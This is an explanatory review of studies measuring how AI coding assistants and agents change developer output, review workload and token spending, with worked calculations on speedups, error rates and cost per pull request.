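Engineers' accounts suggest that the agents changed which tasks they took on. One of the 609 respondents to a survey after an internal event about agents described "larger changes that I never would have taken on in the past", such as splitting a huge test project into five files. Others kept several jobs going at once. Some of the extra pull requests may therefore be what Cunningham and Whitfill call Cadillac tasks.

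Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their study. A count of merged pull requests favors small changes and can miss drawbacks such as more complicated code. Their count covered only one of the systems where Microsoft keeps its code, and the study describes a single company over about four months. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools, encourages its staff to use them and owns the maker of Copilot CLI. They accept that this may have influenced their questions and interpretation. It is a reason for extra caution about the comparison between the two agents, in which Microsoft's own product came out ahead.

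### Studies that found no change

Other studies found no measurable gain. *Equal Access, Unequal Gains?* (2026) summarises one by Stray and colleagues, who examined 703 code repositories over two years, before and after AI tools became widely available. The study tracked six measures of activity, including commits (saved sets of changes) and lines added per week. Activity did not increase significantly, although the developers reported feeling more productive. Murphy-Hill and colleagues mention a second study, of three agile teams, that found no change in the number of commits.

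Comparing the same people before and after is weak evidence for a causal claim in either direction. A team may commit less because a project is ending or the company is reorganising, which could hide a real gain. Stray and colleagues also followed only 39 developers, and a study that small could easily miss a gain of 25%. Even Microsoft's Copilot trial, with more than 1,600 developers, had a preliminary estimate that was uncertain by about 28 points either way. "No significant change" in the Stray study therefore means that the researchers could not detect one.

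*Dear Diary* (Butler, Suh and colleagues, 2024), a randomised trial of AI coding tools among developers doing their normal work at Microsoft, found no significant change in merged pull requests. Jenna Butler, who led the trial, later helped write the study of the 2026 rollout, which had a more positive result. The tools had improved a great deal by then, but the later study also compared users of the agents with people who chose not to use them, instead of assigning developers at random. It's not possible to tell how much each change contributed to the difference.

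### Following developers over time

Long-term studies can show whether an early effect lasts, but few of them measure finished work. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed professional engineers on the same topics in October 2024 and April 2025, and 95 people answered both times. Most reported spending less time on development tasks, and 82% reported spending less time writing code. They consistently felt more productive, but their concentration and mental effort got worse. Vella and Blincoe suggest that some of the time saved went into directing the AI and checking and correcting its output.

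The questionnaires did not measure output, so they can't show that anyone produced more. They also accepted only people who were using an assistant at the time, which biases the answers towards satisfied users. An engineer who tried one, found it unhelpful and gave up by April would have been excluded.

*Evolving with AI* (2026) compared survey answers with logs of developers' activity. In the survey, 82.3% of respondents thought AI tools had made them at least slightly more productive. In the logs, the number of characters typed grew by 587 a month for AI users and by 75 for non-users. However, typed characters are a poor measure of finished work, and people who choose to use AI may differ in other ways from those who don't.

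*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), the largest recent study, covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026. Demirer, Musolff and Yang matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. Developers who had not adopted one in the same year would have been an unreliable comparison, because many of them may have been using AI privately. They estimated that autocomplete raised commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to about 140%, and adding agents that work unattended brought it to about 180%.

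This design is stronger than a plain before-and-after comparison because the matched pairs had similar trends before adoption, and the researchers ran the same analysis on non-AI tools as a check. But a developer may start using an agent because a demanding new project is beginning, and would then have written more code anyway. As a partial test of this, the randomised trials estimated that autocomplete raised commits by about 14%, with a standard error of 10 points, well below Demirer and colleagues' estimate of 40%. The difference may come from the study design, or developers on public projects may gain more than company staff.

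### Why the results conflict

In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed 45 studies of coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity or something close to it, with a typical study using about five. Among studies of how long tasks took, some timed people, some asked them to estimate a percentage, and others asked whether they agreed that they worked faster. Wittig and colleagues concluded that such studies can usually be compared only on whether time went up or down, not by how much.

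The size of the gain can depend heavily on what a study measures. Demirer and colleagues estimate that agents working alongside developers raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and software releases by 20%. Developers also disagree about what to count. Chen, He and Williams (2026), in *Beyond the Commit*, collected 2,989 survey responses at the bank BNY Mellon and found conflicting views of how useful the tools were. Their interviews with eleven developers identified six factors that a fair measure of productivity would need to include.

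The studies also examined different groups of developers. The typical participant in Peng and colleagues' study was a freelancer from India or Pakistan who earned less than $20,000 a year, while Google studied its own staff. In the preliminary results from Microsoft's Copilot trial, developers with less than about three years at the company gained roughly 55%, while those who had been there longer gained nothing. Google's trial found weak evidence that senior engineers gained more than junior ones. Wittig and colleagues found that most studies that looked at experience reported larger gains for junior developers, but that results for senior developers were mixed.

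Researchers rarely check for such differences. Of the 27 studies in the review that set out to measure productivity, only 15 discussed any factor that might have influenced the result. Those 15 studies covered 44 factors, 21 of which appeared only in METR's early-2025 paper.

The tasks and tools vary just as much. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments on AI in many occupations and reports gains of about 20–60% in controlled trials and 15–30% in the field. More than 70% of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks. Most also tested OpenAI's GPT models or specialised tools, so they are weak evidence about today's agents.

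The results depend on whether researchers measure the work or ask the developers. Wittig and colleagues sorted 167 results by direction. The table splits them by the source of the evidence and by how the researchers reported it, leaving out 37 results that were only percentages of answers.

| Type of result | Number | Positive | No change | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' perceptions | 90 | 71.1% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
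| Objective measures | 77 | 54.5% | 29.9% | 14.3% |
| Tendency described in words | 54 | 81.5% | 5.6% | 13.0% |
| Statistical test | 76 | 53.9% | 31.6% | 13.2% |

More than half of the objective results are positive, so the gains are not only perceived. But objective measures are about twice as likely as perceptions to show no change or a loss. These figures are only a rough guide, because they weight small and large gains equally and some studies contributed several results.

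Part of the gap comes from how survey questions are worded. Many surveys measure agreement with a statement such as "My productivity is improved using the AI tool". Someone who disagrees may have noticed no difference or may have slowed down, and researchers can't tell which, so they can record real losses as "no change". Developers were far more critical when researchers asked about the tool itself. Five of the eight such results in the productivity studies were negative, mostly because the assistant had produced incorrect code.

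## Are gains smaller on large tasks, and why?

Most of the timed trials involved short jobs. METR asked developers to split any task that would take more than two hours, and the exercises set by Google and by Peng and colleagues took under three hours on average. Evidence on larger work comes from company records, tests of agents working alone and case studies. Most of it suggests that the percentage gain shrinks as the work gets more complicated and the code gets older, though large repetitive jobs such as migrations may be an exception. A smaller percentage gain can still save more time, since saving 10% of a 500-hour project frees 50 hours, while halving a two-hour bug fix frees one.

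### Writing code is only part of the work

Suppose a developer works 40 hours a week and spends 12 of them, or 30%, writing code. An assistant that doubles coding speed saves six hours, so the same work takes 34 hours. If the developer fills the six hours with the same mix of work, output rises by about 18% (40 / 34 ≈ 1.18).

To get the general formula, call the original time 1. Let *s* be the share of that time that the assistant speeds up, and *k* the speedup on that share. The rest of the work still takes 1 − *s*, and the assisted part now takes *s* / *k*. The overall speedup is the old time divided by the new:

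overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s* / *k*)

With *s* = 0.3 and *k* = 2, the speedup is 1 / 0.85, or 1.18. As *k* grows, *s* / *k* shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1 / (1 − *s*). For *s* = 0.3 that is 1 / 0.7, or 1.43, so even an assistant that wrote code instantly would raise output by at most 43%. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much extra processors can speed up a program.

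| Share of work the assistant speeds up | Overall speedup if that share is twice as fast | Five times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.32 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| 70% | 1.54 | 2.27 | 3.33 |

The 30% is only an illustration, and the share of the work that a tool speeds up can matter more than how much it speeds up that share. Doubling the speed of 70% of the work makes the whole task 1.54 times as fast, while making 30% of it instant makes the task 1.43 times as fast. Agents that look up code, run tests and draft documentation therefore have a larger maximum gain than autocomplete, even if they write code no faster.

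The formula leaves out any work that the assistant adds. If the developer spends three extra hours a week checking and correcting the assistant's code, the week's work takes 37 hours and the gain falls from 18% to 8%. With six extra hours, the gain would fall to zero.

On a large project, developers probably spend more of their time agreeing on what to build, fitting the change around other teams' work and getting approvals, which makes *s* smaller. In a GitHub study summarised by MIT Sloan, Demirer and colleagues divided development into six stages, from writing lines of code to releasing a finished product. AI tools worked well in the early stages, but Demirer said people still have to do some technical tasks that AI does badly. This fits the study's estimate that agents increased lines of code far more than releases.

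### Old code and large codebases

Yegor Denisov-Blanch's research group at Stanford University has the code history of more than 100,000 engineers at over 600 companies, most of it from private repositories. Instead of counting pull requests, the group built a model that scores each code change much as a panel of 10 to 15 independent experts would, and reports a correlation above 0.85 with such panels. It treats quick repairs to recently written code as rework, which reduces the gain. Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Will AI Replace Software Engineers?*, gave these estimates of how much AI raised output:

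| Setting | Simple tasks | Complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| New project | 35% to 40% | 10% to 15% |
| Existing project | 15% to 20% | 0% to 10% |
| Popular language (such as Python or Java) | 20% to 25% | 10% to 15% |
| Niche language (such as COBOL or Haskell) | 0% to 5% | -5% to 5% |

In new projects, the gain was about 25 percentage points smaller on complex tasks than on simple ones. On simple tasks, it was about 20 points smaller in existing projects than in new ones. The gain was therefore smaller on complex tasks in new projects than on simple tasks in existing ones. Large tasks are often complex, but a task can also be large because it repeats a simple change many times.

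Denisov-Blanch called these figures rough guidelines, and a heading on the same slides gives the gain for simple tasks in new projects as 30–35% instead of 35–40%. The comparison by project age covers 136 teams at 27 companies, according to AI Engineer's *Does AI Actually Boost Developer Productivity?*, a written version of an earlier talk by Denisov-Blanch. Some teams' productivity fell by as much as 20%, and Denisov-Blanch said the reasons were not yet clear. Teams were not randomly assigned to old or new projects, so those that maintain old systems may differ from the others in ways that also affect the gain. The data end in early 2025, before most developers used agents.

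The evidence on codebase size is much weaker. Denisov-Blanch showed a curve in which the gain falls sharply as a project grows from 1,000 to 10 million lines, but labelled it illustrative. This decline is a hypothesis, though it has plausible mechanisms. Developers in METR's early-2025 study, whose projects averaged 1.1 million lines, also said that AI did worse on large, old projects.

One reason is that the code doesn't fit in the context window. If a line of code takes about ten tokens, a window of one million tokens holds about 100,000 lines, a tenth of METR's average project. The agent has to search for the relevant files and can miss one it had no reason to look for. Filling the window doesn't solve this, because accuracy drops as the context grows. Denisov-Blanch cited a test in which one model's score fell from about 90% to 50% when it had 32,000 tokens to read, although its window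 was much larger. The test used older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer ones probably do better.

Dependencies cause a different problem, because changing one piece of code can break another that relies on it. Suppose the online shop's agent renames the field that stores a discount and updates every file in the website's repository that uses it. A program in another repository, which prints invoices every night, still looks for the old name. The website's tests all pass, but the invoices go out without discounts.

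Much of this knowledge is not written down. *One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) follows an engineer who used agents to build a product on top of older systems at Itaú Unibanco, a large Brazilian bank. The most frequent source of rework was undocumented contracts, the rules for how one system must call another. The agents could not have found these rules by searching, however large their context windows.

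### How errors build up over a long run

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its mistakes are independent, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the job. The chance of finishing *n* steps without a mistake is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 90% for 10 steps, 37% for 100 and 5% for 300. Agents can make hundreds of tool calls in response to one message, so on these assumptions they would nearly always fail at long jobs.

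Agents can finish longer tasks than their error rate per step suggests because they can catch and repair mistakes. An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of steps and can't repair any has a 37% chance of finishing 100 steps. If the project's tests catch nine mistakes out of ten and the agent always fixes what they catch, the error rate falls to 0.1% and the chance rises to 90%. At 1,000 steps, the chance is back down to 37%, so good tests let the agent work about ten times as long at the same odds but don't remove the limit. In an old project whose tests catch only half the mistakes, the chance of finishing 100 steps is 61%.

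Starting again also helps. With a 37% chance of success per attempt, three attempts give about a 75% chance that at least one succeeds, but take up to three times as many steps. Checking the work in parts takes fewer steps. If the agent has to redo all 100 steps whenever a final check fails, it needs about 273 steps on average to get a correct result. If it can check after every ten steps and redo only the part that failed, it needs about 111.

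These calculations assume that the agent can tell when it has failed, and that failures are random. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives evidence against the second assumption. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If failures were random, nearly every task would have had mixed results. Retrying helps on the tasks with mixed results, but not on those the agent can't do.

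This research includes no per-step error rate for current agents, so the 99% is only an example. However, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) reports that agents struggled more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for single steps.

The most harmful mistakes may be ones that no test would catch. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye tested models on the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. For one task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a small pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. No later step produced an error message, and Astra mistakenly reported the missing answers as a key finding about those models.

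### How long a task can agents finish?

METR measures agents by their time horizon. It pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, records how long they take, and runs each agent six times on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success, so an agent with a two-hour horizon is expected to succeed half the time at tasks that take a person two hours. When an agent succeeds, it usually finishes several times faster than a person.

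METR's tasks are now too easy to measure the most capable agents reliably. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even an expanded set as nearly saturated by February 2026. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

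On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with far longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America summarised MIT Technology Review's coverage of it in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Agents kept improving exponentially on tasks that a computer can check but did worse on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did reach "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

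The horizons are also less exact than they look. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling rate changed by less than 10%, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that, among tasks that take humans about two to 30 minutes, longer ones are barely harder for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty climbs steadily with length. The tenfold increase from 30 minutes to five hours therefore adds much more difficulty than the tenfold increase from three minutes to 30.

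METR warns that its tasks are much cleaner than real work. They are self-contained, have clear success criteria, and test what a new hire or a freelancer with little background could do. A developer who knows the project well may finish the same job much sooner, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily replace eight hours of that developer's time.

Company data point the same way. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on tasks its employees assigned them than on METR's original tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared internal figures from OpenAI and Google with horizons estimated from benchmark scores. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's estimates are extrapolations, not METR measurements, and METR expects horizons to vary by several orders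 of magnitude across different kinds of valuable work. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but the estimates would have to be too high by a factor of more than 30 for it to disappear.

Epoch AI gave models work that its staff do regularly and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met that standard, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, which lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In an earlier round, published in October, Hong and colleagues found that the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met on average 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work.

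A score of 65% doesn't mean that the agent saves 65% of the time, because a person still has to find and fix the errors. Hong and colleagues wrote that Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every one of those tasks if a human had submitted it. The test is a limited guide to programming, because most of its tasks were research and design work, and the models did better on clearly defined jobs such as coding and data analysis. Epoch had also dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, so the test left out work the models could already do well.

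### One engineer in place of four

The project at Itaú Unibanco is a more favourable case. In August and September 2025, one engineer with more than eight years' experience, including four with the bank's systems, built a platform that lets people without an account sign documents digitally. The bank had planned for four people to do the work in six three-week sprints, and the engineer finished it in three sprints.

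The engineer used several agents, with different amounts of supervision. One turned business needs into requirements, and another read all nine of the project's repositories and drafted detailed specifications. The engineer used GitHub Copilot for the parts that contained business rules, reviewing each piece of code. Devin, an agent that can work unattended, built routine parts such as message queues and connections to other systems. Automatic checks blocked any code that failed security scans or missed the test coverage target, and a person approved each release.

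The engineer accepted 90% of the AI-written code without structural changes. All 113 integration tests, which check that the parts work together, passed, and reviewers found one defect before release and none afterwards. The bank's records suggest the engineer worked about 405 hours. The project took one person nine weeks instead of the planned 72 person-weeks, a cut of 87.5%, which matches the reported saving of more than 85% in direct staffing cost. The reported saving excludes the cost of running the agents.

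The savings are measured against a plan, and nobody knows whether four people would have needed all six sprints. The engineer also collected the data, although managers reviewed it. Output per hour rose more than fivefold between the first sprint and the last, but Vilas Boas and colleagues attribute part of the rise to a shift towards work on the user interface, which the bank's scoring system rates more highly. They think newer models would do better.

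Even on this project, a finished piece of work took 15 to 20 days to get through the process, and that time did not fall as output rose. It depended on test windows, accessibility approvals and handovers to other people, so faster coding did not shorten it. The project still finished early because the engineer had several pieces of work under way at once.

Published projects like this one are a selected sample. Companies have more reason to write about projects where the approach succeeded than about those their staff had to finish by hand. They may also pick their best engineers and most suitable projects for such experiments. The Itaú case shows that one experienced person with agents can do a job planned for four, but not how often that happens. Vilas Boas and colleagues concluded that the approach depends on the engineer's knowledge of the institution, because that knowledge replaces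 the checks that teammates would otherwise provide.

### Why large mechanical jobs may gain most

The reasons for expecting small gains on large tasks apply poorly to a migration that repeats much the same edit across thousands of files. Such a migration needs little design, so an agent can speed up a large share of the work. The old program also provides a check, since the new one should behave the same way. The work often splits into independent pieces, so an error in one file need not spoil the others. METR wouldn't count such a job as a long task, because it treats solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

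Some of the evidence supports this view. In the Stanford figures, gains were 15–20% on simple tasks in existing projects, larger than on complex tasks in new ones. Heilman and colleagues' study of Copilot at Microsoft found that pull requests touching seven or more files increased the most. TFD's reanalysis of METR's later trial found larger savings on tasks where developers expected to save at least an hour. But none of these studies timed a migration with and without an agent, so the argument rests mainly on how such jobs are structured.

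A made-up example shows how much the speedup could depend on review time. A team has to update 1,000 files, each of which takes an hour by hand. An agent updates 950 of them correctly, and people do the other 50. Setting up the agent takes 20 hours. If reviewing each file takes six minutes, the job takes 170 hours (20 for setup, 50 for the manual updates and 100 for review), a speedup of nearly 6. If reviewing each file takes half an hour, the job takes 570 hours and the speedup is under 1.8.

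Review takes longest where tests are poor and dependencies between files are undocumented, which is common in the old systems that companies most need to migrate. The Stanford data showed almost no gain on complex work in niche languages such as COBOL, which many old business systems still use. Those figures date from early 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since, but a bank replacing a COBOL system is still likely to gain less than a team updating a well-tested Python library.

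## Does heavier use bring more output, and at what price?

Developers with similar jobs can differ widely in how much they use an agent. Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, found that in May 2026 more than half of the developers in its data used less than $100 worth of tokens a month. The mean was $248, and the top 1% used about $2,450 or more. Heavy users also merge more pull requests. An employer setting a budget needs to know whether using more tokens raises output or whether people who produce more need more tokens.

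### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double merged pull requests per person within twelve months. The company paid for Cursor and Claude Code and did not limit token use. Researchers led by Hao He studied the results in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The paper does not name the company, which supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

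The researchers compared each developer's output with that developer's earlier output, using colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months to account for company-wide trends. Comparing users with non-users would have overstated AI's effect, because early adopters were already opening far more pull requests than their colleagues before they started using it. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26 after starting to use AI, while those colleagues go from 20 to 22. The developer's output grows by a factor of 1.3 and the colleagues' by 1.1, so the gain linked to AI is 1.3 / 1.1 ≈ 1.18, or about 18%.

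The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, which is 2.09 times as many. The researchers' main estimate of the gain within each developer is smaller, at 1.46 times, because it removes everything that affected the whole company in a given month. It has two parts, a jump of about 12% when a developer first uses AI and a further gain that grows with use:

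output relative to before = *e*^0.11 × (1 + *C*)^0.025

Here *C* is the number of AI-written lines the developer had accumulated by the previous month. The published figures imply that *C* was roughly 50,000 by April 2026, which makes the first factor 1.12, the second 1.31 and their product 1.46. At 100,000 lines the product would be only 1.49. In this model, about half of the gain comes from the first 50 lines, which would make the product 1.23, and each later doubling of *C* raises output by less than 2%. The second factor is only an association, since developers who ship more code accumulate more AI-written lines.

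The direction of the effect is better established than its size. The researchers' estimates of the average gain after adoption ranged from 14% to 42%, depending on the method. The two most cautious methods gave 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant at the 5% level. Those methods attribute the steep rise of early 2026 to the calendar period rather than to adoption, and they probably understate a gain that grows over time. The researchers could not separate the effect of practice from the effect of better models. When they tested an invented model release in August 2025, it appeared to change output as much as the real releases did.

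Gains depended more on the age of the code than on seniority. Developers gained about 44% in repositories created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, which was not statistically significant. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, which may explain part of the difference, but the pattern fits METR's early-2025 trial and the Stanford figures. Engineers at different levels gained similar amounts. Managers gained the most, about 86%, probably because they had been writing little code before.

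This company was close to an ideal place for AI to raise output, with enthusiastic management, many new repositories and free use of the tools. The researchers think its results are better read as an upper bound than as an industry average.

### Did developers game the target?

A target that counts pull requests gives people a reason to split their work into smaller ones, so the researchers ran four checks. They first checked the timing of the increase. Pressure from management should have raised everybody's count soon after the June 2025 announcement, but output barely changed then and rose when each developer began using AI.

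Pull requests also got larger, which suggests that developers were not just splitting the same work into more of them. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. The third check sorted pull requests by kind, using titles and branch names. After allowing for each developer's past, features had grown 2.1 times and bug fixes 2.6 times, against 1.8 times for all pull requests, so the growth did not come mainly from routine upkeep. Developers were also active on 15.2 days a month, up from 14.1, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. The extra days explain at most a fifth of the total gain.

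These checks make deliberate gaming unlikely, but they give little evidence of how useful the extra code was. AI-written code tends to be wordier, and METR's developers wrote more lines with AI even though they took longer. At this company, lines per pull request rose but the number of files did not, which wordier code would explain. The large growth in bug fixes is also ambiguous, because developers may have been fixing old bugs or new ones.

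### What happened to code review

This company faced the same problem as the invented online shop, where a backlog built up behind the single reviewer, but on a much larger scale. Its pull request volume grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The company kept up mostly by handing review to AI tools.

| Share of pull requests | Before the target | By April 2026 |
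|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many as before without commenting. Careful review also stayed slow. Before volume grew, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests with a written comment from a person took about 63 hours or more from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company's overall figure recovered only because fewer changes went through this kind of review.

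The researchers found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier one) fell slightly. Developers opened a bug fix within a week of merging an AI-written change more often than after other changes, but they also opened new features more often, by a similar amount. They were busier overall, with no sign of extra repair work. These tests are weak because a revert rate misses faults that nobody notices or that someone repairs in a later change, and the study had no data on breakdowns or on how easy the code was to maintain.

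*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also found a decline in review comments, in the repositories of 224 organisations working on AI. Comments per thousand lines had fallen by about half since early 2024, both on changes with detectable AI use and on the rest. Unlike at He's company, people there reviewed about 80% of the changes without detectable AI use throughout the period. So reviewers may be commenting less on longer changes without skipping them.

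### What an extra pull request costs

The company's monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, about 20 times as much. Over the same period, pull requests per developer rose to about 1.7 times their earlier level, so spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

A company can calculate two costs per pull request from such figures. The average cost is total spending divided by total pull requests, which in April 2026 was $856 / 44.3, or about $19. The marginal cost is the extra spending divided by the extra pull requests. The 1.7-fold rise in pull requests implies about 26 per developer in July 2025, so the company spent $814 more per developer for about 18 more pull requests, or about $45 each. Neither cost includes the time of engineers and reviewers. The tenfold rise may be overstated, because some developers were still using Cursor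 in July 2025 and the dollar figures exclude it.

Jellyfish's *Is “tokenmaxxing” cost effective?* (2026) covers 12,000 developers at 200 companies in the first quarter of 2026 and estimates costs from Anthropic's published prices. Jellyfish sells tools for tracking this spending, so it has a commercial interest in the question.

| Developers, by token spending | Spending in the quarter | Merged pull requests | Average cost per pull request |
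|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $3 | 11 | $0.27 |
| Highest fifth | $1,822 | 23 | $79 |

Jellyfish itself gives $89 per merged pull request for the highest fifth, perhaps because it averaged each developer's own ratio. Either way, the average doesn't show what more spending buys, because the lowest fifth merged 11 pull requests with almost no AI. The highest fifth spent $1,819 more and merged 12 more pull requests, or about $152 for each extra one, nearly twice the average.

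The $152 per additional pull request is an average over the whole increase in spending from $3 to $1,822. If the number of pull requests is proportional to spending^*e*, with *e* constant, the next one costs the average price per pull request divided by *e*. The two rows of the table give an *e* of about 0.115, so the next pull request for someone in the highest fifth would cost about $79 / 0.115, or $690. Two points are too few to establish the shape of a curve, but the calculation shows how quickly the price can rise.

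These prices are still small beside a salary. If a developer costs an employer $50,000 a quarter, each pull request in the lowest fifth costs about $4,500 in staff time. Even if the extra tokens caused only one of the 12 extra pull requests, that one would have cost $1,819. The stronger objections to such spending are that the extra pull requests may be worth less than the usual ones, that colleagues have to review them, and that the tokens may not have caused any of them. The bill does become a serious problem for the very heaviest users. In spring 2026 the biggest spender in Jellyfish's data at times used about $12,500 of tokens in a month, as much as a junior developer earns in the United States.

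The average price American businesses paid for a million tokens has also fallen since, from $1.15 in March to 68 cents by September, according to data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending (Fortune, 2026). The same percentage drop would cut the $152 to about $90. But part of the drop came from businesses switching to cheaper models, which may do less per dollar.

Jellyfish's mid-2026 report, *The State of AI*, used Cursor data from 324 companies to estimate that the heaviest use creates the most value once a merged pull request brings in more than about $69 of revenue. Few companies could work out the revenue from a single pull request, and many useful changes, such as security fixes, bring in none directly. The report also states that the first 0.7 million tokens return almost 11 pull requests per million, while later tokens return less than one per million. The tokens alone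 can't explain this, since 0.7 million tokens cost under a dollar at Ramp's March price. The heavier users in the comparison probably also had more coding to do.

### More use by the same person

Heilman and colleagues measured how the gain from Copilot changes with the amount of use by comparing the heavy and light weeks of 16,223 Microsoft engineers between February and December 2025. They counted every Copilot suggestion, prompt and acceptance as an interaction. The changes below are relative to weeks with similar coding time but without Copilot.

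| Copilot use in the week | Interactions | All pull requests | Pull requests touching seven or more files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1–41 | +21% | +11% |
| Moderate | 42–164 | +39% | +47% |
| High | 165 or more | +41% | +70% |

Total output levels off, rising only about 1% from moderate to high Copilot use. Large pull requests keep increasing, so developers seem to make bigger changes in the weeks they use Copilot most. Because the comparison holds coding time constant, it leaves out any benefit from Copilot freeing up time to code more, and the true gain could be larger.

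Heilman and colleagues ran seven tests of other explanations for the link between Copilot use and output. If engineers were just more energetic in some weeks, their use of Microsoft's AI in Word or Excel should also have risen with output, but that link was close to zero. If a team deadline drove both Copilot use and output, an engineer's Copilot use should have predicted teammates' pull requests, but the association was only 1–2%. Engineers also reviewed more of their colleagues' code in weeks of heavy Copilot use, so they weren't just writing more by reviewing less. The tests can't exclude a week of unusually easy tasks or a burst of motivation, and the researchers accept that only a randomised experiment would settle the question. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found a similar rise in output with more days of agent use.

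The Microsoft study counted interactions, which are a poor guide to cost. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) measured tokens, following 404 engineers at JetBrains for five weeks in the summer of 2026. An engineer made about 10% more commits in a week when they used twice as many tokens (95% interval roughly 2% to 25%). Among weeks with about the same number of commits, those near the top of the range for token use had 39 to 240 times as many tokens as those near the bottom. Differences between individual engineers explained 79% of the variation in token use, and role and team explained almost none of it.

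Agarwal and colleagues also worked out how much extra output goes with ten times the spending in several data sets.

| Data | Comparison | Extra output with ten times the spending |
|---|---|---|
| Jellyfish | Lighter and heavier users | about 40% |
| He's company | The same company over time | at most 76% |
| JetBrains | Lighter and heavier users | about 30% |
| JetBrains | The same engineer in different weeks | about 35% (7% to 109%) |

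The comparisons have different weaknesses, but all of them find that output rises much more slowly than spending. However, counts of commits and pull requests miss some of the work done with the tokens. In a separate survey at JetBrains, technical staff said in 89% of their evaluations of a coding agent that they had used it that week for something besides coding, such as research, planning or data analysis. JetBrains also asked what value the week's work had created, and 59% of the answers included experiments and learning that had not yet produced anything tangible.

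### Does heavy use cause high output, or follow from it?

A developer with more code to write will use an agent more, whether or not it helps. Suppose a developer spends one week building a well-specified feature, runs agents all day and merges eight pull requests. The next week is mostly planning meetings, and the developer hardly uses the agent and merges two. Output was four times higher in the heavy week, but if the developer would have merged six pull requests by hand that week, the agent increased output by only a third.

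Comparisons between people have the same problem. Someone who is good at organising work may both run more agents and finish more tasks, so giving that person's budget to a colleague might produce little extra output. Comparing the same person's weeks helps account for talent but not for workload, which changes every week.

An employer could test whether heavier use raises output by assigning token budgets at random. Suppose it gives half its teams an allowance of $200 per developer per month and the other half $1,000, and changes nothing else. Random assignment would spread busy and quiet teams evenly across the two groups, so any difference in output could be attributed to the allowance. If the second group spends $500 more and merges two more pull requests per developer, each extra pull request costs $250. The employer would have to count every developer in the group they were assigned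 to, including those who didn't spend the larger allowance. Testing several allowance levels would show where more spending stops raising output.

Allowances should be assigned by team, because teammates have to review a developer's extra pull requests. The experiment should run for most of a year, because the gains at He's company built up over nine months. Heilman and colleagues rejected an experiment that takes Copilot away, since it would disrupt people's work and measure the effect of losing a familiar tool. METR found in its later trial that many developers were unwilling to work without AI. A budget experiment avoids most of these problems because everyone keeps the assistant, although some people on the small allowance might turn to personal accounts.

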